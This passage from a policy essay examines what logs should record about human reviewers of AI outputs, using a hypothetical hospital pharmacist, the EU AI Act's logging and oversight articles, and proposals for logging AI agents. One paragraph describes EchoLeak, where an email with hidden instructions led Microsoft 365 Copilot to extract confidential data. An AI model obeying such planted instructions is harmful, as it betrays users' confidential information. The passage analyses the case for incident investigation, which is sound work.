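Investigators need the version number to replay the case on the same system. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance with European law, flags logs that aren't linked to a version. The hospital should also store the screen the pharmacist saw, or enough data to recreate it, because a confidence score in a database is not evidence of what the pharmacist knew if the interface never displayed it.

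The log should record workload because an approval means little if the reviewer could not have refused. A survey of robot safety, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), notes that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that an ordinary log records that an action took place but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. In the pharmacy, the missing facts are the length of the queue, the target for the shift and the databases that her login could open. Janssen has designed an experiment to test his argument on panels of experts but reports no results. The argument is still persuasive, because investigators cannot learn a reviewer's time limit from a log that omits it.

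The sampled estimates are the only record of what she believed about individual outputs. After one approval in 50, she would estimate on screen how likely it is that the prescription she has just released is wrong, and record whether she checked it. She would do this four times in a shift of 200 releases, or 80 times in 20 shifts. The estimate has to be about that prescription, not the system's overall error rate.

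Only one fatal release in 50 would come with an answer, so investigators would usually have to rely on her answers about similar releases. Some people will also give whatever answer looks safest, and being asked may make them check more. A hospital should test this method before relying on it.

### The risk-acceptance entry

A risk-acceptance entry records who accepted which risk, what figures they relied on, what the alternatives were, and when the acceptance expires. It resembles the American military's sign-off for hazards, but it should also record who received it, because a signature does not show what the operators knew. The hospital might fill one in as follows, with test results from the opening example and other details invented.

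| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | The chief pharmacist, who can order extra checks and change the rota |
| What they accept | Pharmacists may approve releases without opening the patient's file, except for opioids, blood thinners and chemotherapy |
| On which figures | Five wrong releases in 9,756, in a test of version 4.1 on past prescriptions: about one in 2,000, or one every ten shifts |
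| Alternatives considered | Opening every file, which at two minutes each would take almost seven more hours per shift; fewer releases per shift |
| Until when | 30 June, or earlier if the supplier changes the software or re-checks suggest a rate above one in 500 |
| Who received this entry | Every pharmacist on the rota, in a message of 4 January that quotes the figures |

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be between one in 6,000 and one in 840, and the chief pharmacist should record that range as well.

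The exception for dangerous drugs would give investigators a clear starting point. If the overdose involved an opioid, the pharmacist who didn't open the file broke the policy, and investigators have to find out why. If it involved an antibiotic, she followed a policy that the chief pharmacist had accepted on her behalf.

An expiry date on a risk acceptance forces someone to look at the figures again, but this is not enough on its own. NASA's managers reviewed the damaged O-rings repeatedly and grew used to the damage. Each renewal should therefore repeat the original limit beside the latest results, so that people don't gradually come to accept a rising error rate as normal.

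### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as medical device law. A prescription checker that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment would be in the later group.

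| Article | Main duty | Applies from | What it omits about the reviewer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers build systems that log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 | In general, who approved an output and what they knew |
| 14 | Providers design systems that people can oversee, and enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 | Any record of whether an overseer was aware of it |
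| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 | Anything the system did not log |
| 26 | Organisations using the system assign competent overseers with training, authority and support, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 | The error rate that overseers received |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents and investigate them | August 2026 | Any set question about why the reviewer approved |

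The Act prescribes minimum contents for a log only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the period of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even with these records, an investigator would learn who approved a false match but not what error rate they had in mind.

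The European Commission's *Article 26* requires human overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital that gave its pharmacist 2.4 minutes per prescription and no access to patients' weights would struggle to show that it had supported her. But the article does not require the hospital to record her workload, so an investigator might have to reconstruct it from old rotas.

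Training records may become less informative. The 2026 amendments replaced a duty to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy with a duty to "take measures to support" it, and added that employers need not guarantee any individual's level. A certificate of attendance could satisfy the new duty but would show almost nothing about what the pharmacist had understood.

Under Article 73, providers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates its own system, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed,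 so it is unclear how much the article requires before December 2027. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a hospital overdose would normally be reported through the separate system for devices.

The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission consulted on draft guidance and a standard incident template in autumn 2025. Adding a field to that template for the error rate the reviewer had been given would take very little effort.

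Many existing systems will be exempt from the new duties for years. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Technical standards could fill some of the gaps, because the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but leaves the design of the log open (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). The European standards bodies held a public enquiry on a draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, until 20 August 2026. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), they are instructed to cover the elements of Article 12. Article 12 leaves out the reviewer's knowledge, so they are not obliged to add it. The international project ISO/IEC 24970 also concerns the logging of AI systems,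 not what their users believe.

### Recorders in vehicles

Vehicle rules are better at establishing whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane without constant driver supervision. Each must carry a recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and why, and when the driver overrode it. Ordinary crash recorders add a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data.

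Together, these records could prove that a driver failed to respond to a takeover request, but not whether he noticed the request, thought the car would cope, or had ever learned the car's limits. The regulation also does not cover driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, so for those systems investigators may have to rely on whatever data the manufacturer chose to store.

### Proposals for AI agents

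When an AI agent carries out a task using software tools, the log is longer and the approval is a smaller part of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three kinds of evidence. *Activity logs* hold prompts, outputs, reasoning traces and anything the agent read. *System documentation* covers versions, changes and training. *Tool information* covers what each tool allowed the agent to do and any errors it returned. Under this proposal, developers would put the less sensitive parts in an incident report and keep the rest for investigators.

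They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The question about the pharmacist is similar. Copilot's reasoning traces might help show which happened, but they note that such traces do not always match the process that produced the output, just as people's explanations of their own decisions can be wrong.

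Their proposal has no field for what a human approver knew. It sorts only the agent's "cognitive errors" into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, but investigators could apply the same list to the approver. A pharmacist's failure to notice the blank weight field would be an observation failure, which fits over-trust, while a decision to go on after seeing it may have been risk acceptance.

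Other proposals do name the approver. *Traccia* (2026), a compliance platform, stores the approval, the reviewer's identity and any comments. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record for each piece of work by software agents, with a mandatory field for the accountable owner and an optional one for reviewers. They cite a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. If logs of such approvals contain only a name and the word "approved", they repeat the pharmacist's problem on a large scale.

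*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* comes nearest to what an investigator needs. It proposes logging when authority passes between person and system, when oversight took place and who owned the final decision. Those records would help identify constraint, but they do not include what the person believed the system's error rate to be. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), even reconstructing events is difficult when several agents are involved, because no single log captures the whole decision.

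### Objections to keeping these records

The audits of medication alerts found that people who have to give a reason hundreds of times will type anything. This is a good argument against requiring a reason for every approval, and it is why the sampled estimates require a number only four times a shift. Most of the other records need no typing.

Staff may object that logging every file they open and every second they spend is surveillance. Managers could use the log to punish slow workers, which would discourage the checks it is meant to record. Workers might also open files just to make it look as if they had checked them. The hospital can reduce these problems by releasing individual records only after an incident and showing managers only averages. Article 26 will require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and the hospital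 could agree these limits with them then. It should also tell staff that the limits will not bind a court.

Privacy is also a reason not to record who checked a result. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm whose new log identifies the customer organisation using the system but not the person checking its results. The researchers warn that adding the person could conflict with data privacy. Ezell and his colleagues recommend anonymised user identifiers. But if nobody can reverse the anonymisation, investigators cannot compare the pharmacist's decisions on quiet and busy nights. Identifying her by a code, with the key held separately, would protect her privacy day to day and still let an investigator find her records.

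A log for a workflow like hers needs little storage. If each approval takes up one megabyte, including a screenshot, a year of daily shifts comes to 73 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Setting up the log need not take much work either. The firm in *Engaged AI Governance* took about 32 person-hours. Video, vehicle sensors and long agent sessions take far more space, so it makes sense to keep their full detail only briefly and extend the period when something goes wrong.

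The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer, because a patient's lawyer could use a signed entry against the hospital, just as they could use an unfavourable audit. Ezell and colleagues report that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents. The entry can also help the hospital, since it may show that the risk was small and the alternatives worse, but only if the decision was defensible. Organisations with the most to hide will therefore still prefer not to keep a record. A legal duty to keep the entry, like a duty to test and monitor, would remove the advantage of not having one.

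Secret operations should still keep records, because access to a classified log can be restricted to people with security clearance, including investigators. The AI Act will not require armed forces to keep such logs, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. It also exempts police forces' sensitive operational data from the monitoring and incident-reporting duties in Article 26.

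### Who holds the log, and for how long

The organisation that keeps the log is often the one under investigation. Ford decrypted the gaze data from its own cars, and under the AI Act the provider and the hospital will each hold the logs they control. To make tampering easier to detect, software can compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of each entry and include it in the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The hospital could still rebuild the whole chain, or cut off the end, unless it regularly sends the latest fingerprint to somebody outside. The outsider would receive only a string of characters to compare later, not patient data.

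Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature on such a log does not establish that the record is complete or true, and their own format does not prevent deletion. Janssen adds that an unaltered record may still lack the fact in dispute. For example, if the pharmacy's software never stored the length of the queue, investigators cannot recover it from a fingerprint.

Keeping records for six months is enough to investigate an overdose that doctors notice the same night, but not a missed cancer, which may come to light years later. In Minab, the analyst's note about the school was roughly seven years old when the missiles hit. Suppliers may delete their copies in less than six months. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy in 2025 of keeping business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for no storage.

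How long the hospital keeps a record should depend on what the record is for. It could delete routine screen images after a year or two, but preserve everything connected with a reported injury until the case closes. It should keep risk-acceptance entries and messages about error rates, which are few and small, for as long as anyone could bring a claim over a decision that relied on them.

Outsiders also need a right to see the records. Article 21 of the AI Act will let authorities demand logs under a provider's control, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that this too was postponed to December 2027. The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order a company to preserve data, but only for systems the Office supervises, and those exclude systems related to products such as medical devices. For other cases, a hospital's contract with its supplier can give an independent investigator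 the right to get the supplier's logs and run the old version of the model. The hospital has a better chance of getting these terms before an accident, because the supplier has much less reason to agree afterward.

### The pharmacist's log, filled in

In the opening example, the log for the fatal release contained only a prescription number and the word "approved". With the records above, it would begin with the time (02:14), the software version (4.1) and an image of the screen, which showed "release" and a blank weight field but no warning. The remaining entries would depend on what had happened.

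| Explanation | Error rate she had received | Queue and access | What she did | Her recent estimates for similar releases | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 1 in 2,000 | Four waiting, file available | Approved after nine seconds, file unopened | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| Risk acceptance | 1 in 2,000 | Four waiting, file available | Approved after nine seconds, file unopened | 1 in 2,000 | Her note at 01:50: "Skipping file checks tonight, a few may be wrong" |
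| Reliance under constraint | 1 in 2,000 | 61 waiting, file access denied | Tried to open the file, then approved | 1 in 2,000 | Her request for a second pharmacist, refused at 23:40 |
| False error rate | 1 in 100,000 | Four waiting, file available | Approved after nine seconds, file unopened | 1 in 100,000 | Training message repeating the supplier's figure |
| Ordinary pharmacy error | 1 in 2,000 | Four waiting, file available | Read the file and worked out the same wrong dose before seeing the output | 1 in 2,000 | Her calculation |

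Three of the five rows have the same nine seconds and the same unopened file, so a log of her actions alone would not be enough to distinguish them. Her estimates distinguish over-trust from risk acceptance, and the figure she had received distinguishes over-trust from a false error rate. If she had written no note at 01:50, her estimates would still be evidence of risk acceptance, but weaker evidence. If the chief pharmacist had signed an entry allowing unopened files for that drug, he or she would be accountable for the risk, because the user would have been following hospital policy.
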